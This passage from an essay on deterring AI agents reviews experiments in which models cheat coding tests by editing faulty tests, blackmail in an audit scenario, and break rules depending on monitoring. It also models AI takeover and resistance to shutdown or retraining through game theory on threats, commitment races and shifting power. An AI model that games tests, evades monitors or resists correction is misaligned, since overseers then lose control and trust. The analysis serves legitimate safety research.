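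A fair amount of evidence suggests that models respond to hints about what the company wants. In one version of the toner experiment, a policy from the company's board put cost savings first only where the expected fine was smaller than the extra cost of compliance. With the largest fine and a likely audit, an agent that compared the two should have obeyed the regulation. Instead, Gemini and four other models complied at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. They seem to have noticed that the board cared about costs and skipped the calculation.

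Compliance could also rise without any penalty. The models complied 69% of the time on average when the note about the regulation mentioned no fine, and 94% when a remark that local groups were unhappy about companies using uncertified suppliers replaced the regulation in the prompt.

News of a real fine also had a large effect. After a colleague mentioned that another office had just paid one, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92%. Fear could explain the increase, since the news makes punishment seem more likely, but the message also gave a clear hint by ending with a report that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind.

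Ozer and Nti's coding tasks allow a more direct comparison. When told that a human auditor would review every file change, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 75% of runs, down from 97%, and Kimi K3 in 43%, down from 95%. This made little difference to how often DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus cheated, although when they did cheat, their reasoning mentioned the risk of detection about three times as often. One Qwen agent expected a human auditor to understand why it had edited the faulty test.

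The researchers then tried a sentence that made no threat but explained that the written instructions took priority over the test. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs, though five of them had cheated in 88% of comparable runs before. This was an unplanned addition to the study, but the effect is too large to dismiss.

The new wording also told agents that it was acceptable to leave the test failing and report the problem. This is a form of assurance, because an honest agent no longer had to expect rejection. The result may therefore be partly due to condition 5 being met, and testing the rule without the reassurance would help separate their effects.

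Notices about monitoring can even increase rule-breaking. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put agents in teams with a shared chat and forbade them to discuss their tasks. When the instructions mentioned that a human auditor read the chat, 6.3% of agents broke this rule, compared with 3.2% otherwise. Some of the posts reported a faulty test to the team lead, and those agents may have seen the auditor as someone who could help. Few agents posted anything, and most of those that did ran on one model, so the finding needs replicating.

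The audits in the blackmail scenario are the best evidence on the other side, because misbehaviour declined as the stated probability of an audit rose. A reminder to behave should work about as well at 10% as at 95%. But a high probability may also be a stronger hint, since a company that checks almost everything presumably cares more about misbehaviour than one that rarely checks. The post on 22 models makes a different argument, that monitoring and safety instructions probably work in partly different ways because their effects differ in size. That doesn't follow, because a faint hint and a clear one would also have effects of different sizes, even though both work as hints.

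An experiment could separate the explanations by penalizing the agent for doing what its operator wants. For example, an operator might prefer reports in a certain file format, while the agent's hosting company deletes the agent's private notes whenever the agent uses that format. The choice of format should be morally trivial, so that the agent has no other reason to avoid it. The operator should have no use for the notes, or the agent might protect them for the operator's sake, as Penny protected the company's budget. The researchers could then change one thing at a time.

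| What the agent learns | If it fears the loss | If it looks for hints |
|---|---|---|
| The operator wants this format, but the host will delete the notes | It avoids the format | It uses the format |
| The host will delete the notes whichever format it uses | It goes back to the format | It uses the format |
| The operator dislikes the format, but there is no penalty | It has no fear to hold it back | It avoids the format |

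The second row tests assurance, since a threat that still works there can't be working through q − r. No experiment described here varied r this way while holding all else fixed, so condition 5 is the least tested of the three.

Keeling and colleagues' game already resembles the first row, because the stated goal was to score points and avoiding pain conflicted with that goal. Three models gave up points, which supports the explanation that they feared a loss. But the person who set the goal also gave the warning about pain, so a model could easily have guessed that it was supposed to take the warning seriously.

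*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a way to remove such verbal clues. The researchers altered the internal activity of three Qwen models along a direction the researchers associate with pain, and gave the models a choice between neutrally named buttons tied to that signal. If a model avoids a button that no words mark as harmful, it is much less likely to be guessing what the experimenter wants. But the researchers first trained the models to stop denying that they feel pain, and that training could itself change how the models behave. Deterrence also requires a model to respond to a warning about a future signal, which is harder than avoiding one that is already present.

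## Whether threats between people and an AI can be believed

Even an AI that minds being shut down will ignore the threat if it expects nobody to carry it out. The audit experiments varied the chance of getting caught, but condition 4 also depends on whether people who catch an offender will impose a penalty that also hurts themselves.

### A threat in two moves

A small game shows why they might not. A challenger either holds back or attacks. If it attacks, a defender either yields or retaliates.

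| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger attacks and the defender yields | 5 | −5 |
| The challenger attacks and the defender retaliates | −10 | −10 |

The challenger might be an AI that runs a hospital's records, rotas and drug orders, and its attack might be to enter systems the hospital has put off limits. The hospital would rather put up with the breach than shut the AI down, because a shutdown would badly disrupt the wards.

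Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. After an attack, the defender gets −5 if it yields and −10 if it retaliates, so it yields. The challenger expects this, so it compares 5 for attacking with 0 for not attacking, and attacks. Even repeated threats of retaliation beforehand make no difference, because they don't change the payoffs. Brams and Kilgour's *Optimal Deterrence* describes the same problem between nuclear powers, where it would seem better for the side under attack to suffer some destruction than to retaliate and bring on an all-out exchange.

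The result reverses if the defender commits in advance to retaliating automatically after any attack, and the challenger knows it. Attacking would then bring the challenger −10, so it holds back. The defender gets 0 instead of −5 because it gave up the option of not retaliating.

Retaliation can deter an attack without being certain. If the challenger expects it with probability q, attacking is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q, which is negative once q exceeds 1/3. The deterrence formula gives the same answer, with B = 5, L = 15 and r = 0. A device that retaliated 40% of the time would therefore be enough to deter the challenger. If the challenger attacked anyway, by mistake or out of ignorance, the defender would lose 7 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose if retaliation were certain.

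Such mistakes are the main drawback of commitment. In this game every challenger attacks an uncommitted defender, who loses 5 each time. If a share x of challengers would attack even a fully committed defender, that defender loses 10 per attack, or 10x on average. Commitment is better only if x is below one half.

Many threats don't need commitment. If the hospital kept a spare system ready, so that it lost 2 instead of 10 by shutting the AI down, it would shut the AI down out of self-interest. Telling the AI so would be a warning in Schelling's sense. Most penalties that companies can impose on today's agents, such as ending a session, probably do the companies so little harm that they don't need commitment either. Threats become harder to believe as people come to depend on an AI.

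### Can it be rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Cold War philosophers argued about whether a sensible defender could retaliate. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to strike back, because its rival would learn of a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it could be right to form the intention but wrong to act on it, which conflicts with the natural view that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. He explained that a deterrent intention has its own effects on other people, and that when it succeeds, the retaliation never happens.

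A second paradox matters more for credibility. Kavka argued that a rational and morally good person in this position could not form the intention to retaliate. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to do it, so pledging to herself that she will would not produce a real intention. She would first have to become less rational or less good. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, considered the party being threatened. A party that hears a threat to do something mad must think the threatener "either mad or lying", and it is hard to see how that gives it a reason to hold back.

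David Gauthier thought that retaliation could be rational after all. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier held that if forming an intention best serves an agent's aims, it is rational both to form the intention and to carry it out. In the game above, a policy of retaliating is worth 0 to the defender because it prevents the attack, while a policy of yielding is worth −5. A defender who followed Gauthier would adopt the policy of retaliating and stick to it even if the attack came.

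Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka. He replied that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong, even though the first may cause the second. Lewis also gave an argument on Gauthier's behalf. Saying "I shall" is not enough to form an intention, so a defender would have to implant a desire strong enough to make them retaliate, and retaliating would then serve that desire. Lewis answered that if the desire conflicts with everything else the person wants, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

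Lewis seems right that a good plan can include a bad act. But a challenger only needs to predict what the defender will do, and a defender who has acquired the desire to retaliate will do so, whether or not it is rational. People find it hard to give themselves a desire on purpose, but developers routinely change AI systems' dispositions, so an AI might be much better than a person at becoming an agent that follows through on its threats.

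Gauthier later revised his theory in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first wants help and can get it only by sincerely promising to help in return. He is about to retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by breaking the promise. If he always does whatever is best from that moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help. His neighbour knows this, so each of them harvests alone. Gauthier concluded that a rational person should choose between whole courses of action. Promising and then helping is the best course the farmer can choose, because he can't sincerely promise while planning to break his word.

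According to a later paper by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory was supposed to cover both threats and assurances, but the 1994 version covers only assurances. Someone might separate the two because their payoffs differ. A farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had never given it, but a defender who carries out a failed threat gets −10, compared with −5 if he had never made one. If that difference matters to rational agents, they will find each other's promises easier to believe than each other's threats, which would make condition 5 easier to meet and condition 4 harder.

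### What made human threats believable

Lewis thought that the paradox did not apply to the deterrence the United States actually practised. A defender can make others fear its uncontrolled rage, stake its reputation on retaliating, make retaliation automatic, or leave everyone unsure what will happen. None of these requires a calm decision to retaliate when doing so is pointless.

Anger changes what the defender wants when choosing whether to retaliate. If revenge is worth 6 to a furious defender, retaliating brings −4 instead of −10, which is better than yielding at −5. A challenger who knows about the defender's temper will hold back, so it may never harm the defender. The economist Robert Frank's central argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) is that emotions can serve people's interests by committing them to acts that cool calculation would reject. Pride can do the same by making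 it more painful to yield. Lewis saw vengefulness as part of loyalty, and doubted that a man could love his country without being at all inclined to make its enemies his own.

Human anger might make threats against an AI more believable. An AI trained on human writing has seen many accounts of people who took revenge even though it ruined them, so it has some reason to doubt that we would yield just because yielding would hurt us less. People have much less evidence for judging an AI's threats. A language model can produce an angry message whether or not it has any disposition to follow through. Whether models actually bluff is a separate question.

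A defender who cares about reputation also counts the future losses that yielding would bring. If giving in once would invite two more attacks, the defender loses 15 in total by yielding and 10 by retaliating, and so has an ordinary reason to retaliate. A company that runs thousands of AI instances for years has the same reason to enforce its rules, but someone would have to make each new instance aware of past enforcement. Reputation also matters little to a defender who expects no future, such as Kavka's devastated nation or people who have already lost control to an AI.

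Another method is to hand the decision to someone else. The hospital could give an outside regulator the power to shut its AI down. The regulator would be more likely to carry out the shutdown because it would not have to run the wards afterwards. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) credit Schelling with the insight that people can gain an advantage by delegating a negotiation to someone with different incentives. People can only choose among the human delegates available, but they could in principle give an AI delegate almost any preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom, in which rival delegates destroy the gains they were supposed to divide.

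Human delegates can also have second thoughts, as Petrov did, and a machine removes that possibility. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) considers a retaliation machine that would launch American missiles at an attacker. It is milder than the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary Doomsday machine, which would destroy the earth if nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Dworkin points out that a retaliation machine makes the threat more credible, and so an attack less likely, but that nobody can call the missiles off if an attack does come.

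Handing control of the missiles to a machine that always retaliates could raise or lower the overall chance of retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 4% chance of an attack when people control the missiles, and a 50% chance that they would then fire. The overall chance of retaliation is 2%. If the machine cuts the chance of attack to 1%, the overall chance falls to 1%. If it only cuts the chance of attack to 3%, the overall chance rises to 3%, not counting false alarms.

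Some real systems partly resemble the machine. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview about why AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, note that some states have systems designed to retaliate even if an enemy has disabled their command networks. RAND describes Status-6, a Russian underwater drone meant to cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, evade defences by itself and strike the American coast after an attack had destroyed the Kremlin. The drone needs some autonomy because communicating under water is difficult and there might be nobody left to send it new orders.

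### Agents that can read each other's code

The weakness of all these methods is that the other side has to guess whether they will work, since anger can fade and a government can secretly disconnect its machine. Software might allow a better method, because if two AI agents can read each other's code, each can see what the other will do before it acts.

Hadfield and Koh credit the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) with the idea of program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that picks an action, instead of picking one directly, and the programs can read each other. His best-known application is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting is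 better for each player whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect and lose 2 each.

Suppose that both players submit a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each player loses 1. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched loses at least 2, so neither has a reason to switch. The players can therefore cooperate in a single round, without relying on reputation or a court to enforce a contract.

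The same device could support a threat. A defender's program might contain the rule "retaliate if attacked" and no way to reconsider it. A challenger would not attack if it could read the program and knew the program would run. Backward induction no longer leads to an attack, because the defender does not decide again whether to retaliate after being attacked.

Requiring identical programs for cooperation is fragile, since a single extra space in one program's code would make two otherwise cooperative programs defect against each other. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied programs that try to prove how the other program will behave, so that programs written differently can still cooperate. Hadfield and Koh also mention work on agents that predict each other by simulation.

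Language models are much harder to inspect than these short programs. Anyone with a copy of a model can look at its weights, but nobody can read through them and find a rule about retaliation. Hadfield and Koh note that these models have hundreds of billions of parameters, that how they work is still largely mysterious, and that developers cannot be sure what the models are optimising. An agent would also have to show that the code it disclosed was the code it would later run. Program equilibrium therefore describes well what perfect credibility would make possible, but it is weak evidence that any current AI has such credibility.

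### When both sides commit

A challenger can commit too. An AI might become an agent that refuses to respond to threats and will attack no matter what the defender has promised to do. Adding this option to the two-move game gives four combinations, each listed with the challenger's payoff first.

| | Defender stays free to decide | Defender commits to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger stays free to decide** | It attacks and the defender yields (5, −5) | It holds back (0, 0) |
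| **Challenger commits to attack** | It attacks and the defender yields (5, −5) | It attacks and the defender retaliates (−10, −10) |

If the defender commits first and the challenger sees it, the challenger does best not to commit, and there is peace. If the challenger commits first and the defender sees it, committing to retaliate would lower the defender's payoff from −5 to −10, so the challenger gets its way. If each commits before learning what the other has done, both get −10, the worst result in the table for each.

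Refusing to give in to threats helps the challenger only if the defender knows about the refusal before choosing what to do. If the defender's choice is fixed, a committed challenger never does better than an uncommitted one, and it does much worse against a committed defender. In this game, an AI that ignored threats would therefore gain nothing from doing so unless it told others in advance and they believed it.

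Clifton discusses this danger as "commitment races", a term from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel where the other can see it, because then only the other can prevent a crash. AI agents, or the people in charge of them, might likewise rush to commit to carrying out their threats before thinking the commitments through.

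Greater transparency could help or harm. A country that watches its rival closely may notice an attempt to build a doomsday device in time to respond. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel when the other driver can see it, so transparency also makes reckless commitments more useful.

Once a race had started, people would probably lose to a much faster AI, but they have the advantage of being able to commit before the AI exists.

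*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) is more optimistic that a crash can be avoided, because commitments can have conditions. An agent might insist on half of a disputed resource but promise to renegotiate if the other side has made an incompatible demand. It might also start with a broad commitment, such as to be impartial, and settle the details after learning more. Agents in the model can also stop themselves from learning about each other's commitments, to show that an early commitment to a large demand would not influence them. This is risky, because both sides might do it.

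Commitments can also vary in severity. A reader of that post considered two agents that each commit to taking 51% of something. If each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%, both finish with 47%, so only 6% of the prize is lost instead of all of it. Matching the threatened penalty to the offence would similarly reduce the damage from a collision between people and an AI, unless the offence itself was a catastrophe.

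### A promise to simulate a hostile AI

People's chance to commit first inspired Rolf Nelson to propose, in 2007, an odd way to deter a hostile AI after people had lost all power over it. In blog posts that include *Adam Elga on deterrence*, he suggested making the AI suspect that it was living in a simulation whose controller would punish it for harming people.

In Nelson's example, Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would mistakenly build an AI that cares only about its own reward and takes over the world. Nobody knows which of them is competent, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice publicly promises that if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate the AI that Bob would have built and give it the same observations it would have had in reality. If the simulated AI harms people, the friendly AI will cut off its reward.

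If Bob wins and his AI takes over, the AI therefore has to consider that it may be the copy in Alice's simulation. Nelson sets the value of a complete takeover at 1 and the value of a takeover that leaves people reasonably free at 0.999, because a very powerful AI gives up little by sparing them. If the AI assigns probability p to being in the simulation, harming people has an expected value of 1 − p and sparing them has an expected value of 0.999, so it does better to spare them when p is above 0.001.

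So the threat needs very little credibility. In the deterrence formula, B is 0.001 and L is about 1, so q − r only has to exceed 0.001. But this makes the proposal sensitive to any doubt about r. If the AI thought another simulator was equally likely to punish AIs that spared people, the two possibilities would cancel out. Nelson's best answer would be that Alice has made a public promise, while the other simulator is pure speculation.

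One objection is that a hostile AI could alter itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it could not understand threats of this kind. A friendly AI that simulated it would then find that no threat could influence it, and would have no reason to make one. In Nelson's proposal people move first, but this alteration would let the hostile AI move first inside the simulation.

Nelson agreed that deterrence would fail if every AI made itself ignore threats from all agents, even those it considered irrational, and if a simulation of this kind counted as a threat. He saw no reason to accept either assumption, and he asked how his critic defined "threat".

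The first assumption depends on whether the friendly AI would punish deaf AIs too. If it would, a deaf AI that takes over gets 1 if it is in reality and 0 if it is in the simulation, so its expected payoff is 1 − p. Any AI that harms people has the same expected payoff, so deafness gains it nothing. Deafness helps only if it persuades the simulator not to punish deaf AIs. This is the problem of opposed commitments again. Alice made her promise before the AI existed, but the AI altered itself before it heard of the promise, so it is unclear who counts as moving first.

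The second assumption depends on what would have happened if nobody had tried to influence the AI. The simulated copy would never have existed, so rewarding it for sparing people looks like an offer, and ending the simulation early leaves it about where it would have been. Torturing the copy would clearly be a threat. An AI that ignored threats on principle might still accept an offer, so a version of the proposal based on rewards would be harder to block.

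The more serious problem is that if Alice wins the toss, she gains nothing by keeping her promise to simulate Bob's AI, because she already has a friendly AI and no enemy. Gauthier's retiring farmer had at least received help with his crops, whereas Alice would be repaying a favour done for other people, in a world where the coin landed the other way. Nelson tried to limit the burden of such promises with an "Open Promise". People would commit to whatever promise of this general kind an AI later judged best, provided that it took no more than about 0.00001 of their resources and required nobody to do anything they considered blatantly unethical. A less demanding promise is easier to believe, but a hostile AI would still have to believe that Alice would keep it.

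Nelson listed other ways for an AI to be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or reject the idea that it could be in one. Its goals might also concern only things outside any simulation, as with a paperclip maximiser that does not count simulated paperclips. He called the proposal a possible last line of defence and thought it would probably fail, but he said the stakes might make it worth trying. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* later took up the idea and addressed the argument directly to AI systems.

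In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described a similar threat made against a human villain, Dr Evil. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr Evil should let the threat deter him. Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not give in to such a threat. If people who accept the argument would still ignore it, there is some reason to doubt that an AI trained on human writing would act on it, although a stricter reasoner might.

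### Can people commit in a way an AI could check?

Alice needed her promise to be checkable as well as public. Nelson stipulated that the hostile AI had to be able to predict what Alice and her friendly AI would do, and admitted that this might be hard to arrange. Far more ordinary threats face the same difficulty, because people have no source code to hand over and an AI has to judge their commitments from the outside.

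A very capable AI might predict people well enough to tell whether they would carry out a threat. This would help people who meant to follow through and expose those who didn't. Kavka noted that bluffing fails against a shrewd opponent who knows the defender well, and also when the defender is a group that decides collectively. A government or company facing such an AI could well be in both situations. For example, a hospital's written policy of standing firm would not convince an AI that knew its managers would give way.

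Law can bind people to their threats to some extent. Courts enforce contracts, but as Clifton observes, the law doesn't usually let a threatener ask to be jailed for failing to carry out a threat. A legislature could still require operators to suspend any AI system that committed certain breaches. An AI could find such a law in many independent records, which makes it harder to fake than a line in a prompt. The law would be useful because the legislature couldn't repeal it quickly. If people depended heavily on the AI, though, the law would be only as credible as the government's willingness to enforce it when hospital wards stopped working.

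Automatic penalties are more promising for small offences. A company can write a program that cancels an agent's passwords as soon as it touches a forbidden system, and let the agent read the program. Nobody then has to decide after each offence whether the penalty is worth imposing. False alarms still matter because they raise r, but they do much less harm than they do with nuclear weapons, since staff can restore the passwords the next morning.

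Showing an agent the program has two drawbacks. An agent that knows exactly what triggers the penalty can look for a way around it. The agent also sees only what the company chooses to show it, so it can't be sure that the program is running or that the situation isn't a test. This control helps people study the agent, but it also gives the agent a reason to doubt what they tell it. A company could reduce that doubt by never inventing penalties, even in experiments, but it would lose a useful research method, and the agent would still need some way to know that the company had kept to the rule.

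It is no easier for people to check an AI's threats than for an AI to check theirs. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that tools for interpreting a model's inner workings might one day help people verify an AI's commitments. Until those tools are reliable, people threatened by an AI will have to judge the threat by the AI's past behaviour and by what the AI would lose by carrying it out.

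For now, the most dependable way to make a threat against an AI believable is to ensure that carrying it out would do little harm to the people making it. The hospital's spare system makes its threat more credible than any declaration could, because it turns the threat into a warning. But the AI also has to expect the spare system to be available when needed, and a hospital that relies more on its AI each year may let the spare fall out of use.

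## What happens when one side is stronger or growing faster

A hospital that lets its spare system fall out of use can punish its AI this year, but perhaps not in five years. It would then fail condition 6, the lasting power to punish, and an AI that foresaw this could wait. People could foresee it too, and would then have a reason to strike first. The deterrence formula misses this second danger because it covers only the threatened party's choice, but a model from the study of war covers the choices of both sides.

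### Why fight when a deal would cost less?

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some deal should leave both better off than fighting would. In 1995 Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, given this. In the bargaining model that Goldstein takes from this work, A and B can divide a stock of resources or fight over it. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest.

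War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A accepts any share at least as good as war, and B accepts any division that leaves B at least as well off as war. Peace is therefore possible if A's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If the sides are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the resources, p is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so A's share in a peaceful deal can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range becomes 0.72 to 0.92, which is still 0.2 wide because the width always equals d. In this model, inequality alone doesn't cause war. The weaker side gets a worse deal, but both sides still prefer it to fighting.

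The sides may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), and people put their chance of winning at 0.9 while an AI puts its own at 0.5. People then want at least 0.72 of the total and the AI wants at least 0.4, which add up to more than 1, so no deal would satisfy both. At this d, a deal exists only if the two estimates sum to 1.25 or less, so both sides can be a little too optimistic without ruling out a deal.

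Goldstein gives several reasons to expect people and AIs to disagree. Nobody can convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war, and people and AIs have never fought one. Some familiar weapons, such as germs, might do nothing to an AI. Developers have little insight into how a model would pursue its goals.

These are reasons for uncertainty, but uncertainty need not produce disagreement, since two equally uninformed sides might both estimate 50%. Goldstein accepts this and adds that an AI might weigh evidence differently from people, that either side might bluff, and that people might be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI as just a tool may put people's chance of winning at 1. A deal is then possible only if the AI puts its own chance at 0.25 or less.

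His remedies are better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how models work internally, and war games. These seem worthwhile on almost any view of AI. But they can't solve the whole problem, because good measurements might also show people that they are about to fall behind.

### Where the fighting would stop

Once a war starts, both sides may still want to limit it. Schelling thought they often manage this by recognising an obvious line, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. Goldstein uses a game to illustrate the problem. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

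The earlier worry was that AIs may have no cities or civilians for an attacker to spare. Goldstein adds that the computers running an AI may be inside human cities, so an attack on the AI would also kill people. Retaliating in kind is difficult when one side has nothing comparable to what the other has lost. Goldstein mentions one remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that the nuclear powers publish "price lists" stating what they would destroy in return for each attack. A list for people and AIs might match each city with a particular computing centre.

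The price list suggests that the problem is less severe than it looks. Each side needs something it would hate to lose, but it doesn't have to be the same thing for both. Obvious lines also matter most when enemies can't talk, and a language model can negotiate in plain English. Each side would still find it hard to trust the other to respect a line they had just invented.

### When the balance is about to change

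Two sides that agree about the odds of winning a war may still fight if they expect those odds to change. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and a war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both. People have a 0.9 chance of winning now. If they keep the peace, the AI becomes more capable and their chance falls to 0.1.

War now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to people. At best, peace gives them all of the first period's resources plus the most that the AI would leave them in the second, which is 0.28 if their chance of winning is then 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to them, so they fight.

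| People's later chance of winning | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.28 | People attack |
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.60 | A deal exists |

In the first row, both sides could do better than war. If people took everything in the first period and half in the second, they would get 1.5 and the AI would get 0.5, instead of the 0.16 it can expect from war now. The AI would promise this now, but in the second period it could get 0.72 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for half. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to conflict but can't trust each other to keep it.

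Peace is easier to reach when war would be more destructive. If war destroyed more than about 26% of the resources instead of 20%, a deal would be possible even in the first row.

The speed of the change matters too. Suppose there are three periods, and people's chance of winning a war falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. War at the start is worth 2.16 to them. Peace can give them slightly more, 2.2, so a deal is possible. They would get all of the first period's resources and 1.2 of the 2 that remain, because an AI with an even chance of winning in the second period would settle for 0.8. If people's chance fell from 0.9 to 0.1 in a single step, they would attack before the drop. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper by Fearon for the general point that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power.

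The historical evidence is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growth. But Britain gave way to the United States around 1900 without a war. Goldstein describes one theory that a rising power has less reason to demand new terms if it is content with how things stand, for example because it trades profitably.

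Goldstein expects AI to cause unusually large and sudden shifts in power because developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems can help build better AI systems. The second reason is the weakest, because the evidence for it comes from test scores, and a jump in a score doesn't necessarily mean a jump in the chance of winning a war. AI that speeds up AI research is a more serious concern, because it could change the balance of power before people had time to renegotiate. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI improves and how much AI systems can improve other AI systems. These limits would be hard to maintain while rival states were racing each other.

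Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to have an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would people who let an AI improve itself. Compromise is hard because even a partial concession shifts some power. The same problem counts against Goldstein's suggestion of giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, since they could grow stronger there.

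An expected shift in power also damages assurance. An AI that can follow this arithmetic will expect people to attack it however well it behaves, which raises r in the deterrence formula. Rapid growth can therefore weaken the threat both by making later punishment less likely and by making present compliance less safe.

An AI can be the declining side, because developers replace their models and a model's successor may have different goals. Suppose a model has a 0.1 chance of winning a war now and none after it is replaced. War is worth only 0.16 of the first period's resources to it, so people could match that by giving it the same amount. That is a small amount to give up to avoid a war, and people could hand it over at once instead of making a promise. But an AI that can't own anything can't be sure of keeping what it is given.

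### Giving an AI property and contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026) proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. The aim is to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

The analysis starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%, and the first AI has good reason to resist. In the model, an attack by people means shutting the AI down, retraining it or otherwise controlling it completely, and an attack by the AI means permanently taking away people's power. The AI's payoff is listed first.

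| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties would not help, because the AI already expects to be shut down or retrained and a fine would add nothing. In the deterrence formula, this means r is too close to q.

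A right not to be deleted might help a little on its own. Suppose it guaranteed an obedient AI 1,500 even if people exploited it, leaving 3,500 for people. The AI would obey, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and people would exploit it, since leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. But this result depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it needed and still keep 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything the AI gained from it would come out of their share.

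Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce that contract, but nobody could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because there might be no court left after a breach. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has gained more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking.

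That total depends on trade lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But more exchanges are not always enough. If each exchange carried a 0.1% risk of being the last, the expected total could never exceed 3,000, however many exchanges the two sides planned. Trade would be worth more than attack only if the risk were below 0.06%. These numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains from each exchange would make a higher risk acceptable, but an AI that expected people to cancel its rights might reasonably prefer to attack at once.

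Peace through trade also depends on neither side knowing in advance when the last exchange will be. If the AI knew that people would have nothing left to sell after a certain date, it would do best to attack then. People would expect this and attack earlier, and the same reasoning, repeated, could lead one side to attack at the start. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that trade has no fixed end.

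Even if trade is worth more than attacking, some danger remains, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, peace is the better choice for a side that is at least about 17% confident the other will be peaceful. If it is worth 5,500, the required confidence rises to about 67%. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

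Historical evidence suggests that trade makes conflict less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Countries that trade more also tend to fight less, though Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. These cases are only moderate evidence about AI because they involve people who needed roughly the same things and couldn't quickly multiply their numbers.

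### Could trade make the AI too strong?

An AI that owns property can save money and spend it on computing power, weapons or political influence. A reader of *Beyond Control*, an online post in favour of AI rights, objected that AIs with rights would soon outgrow humanity and could then ignore it. This is the problem of the two periods again, with trade funding the shift in the balance of power.

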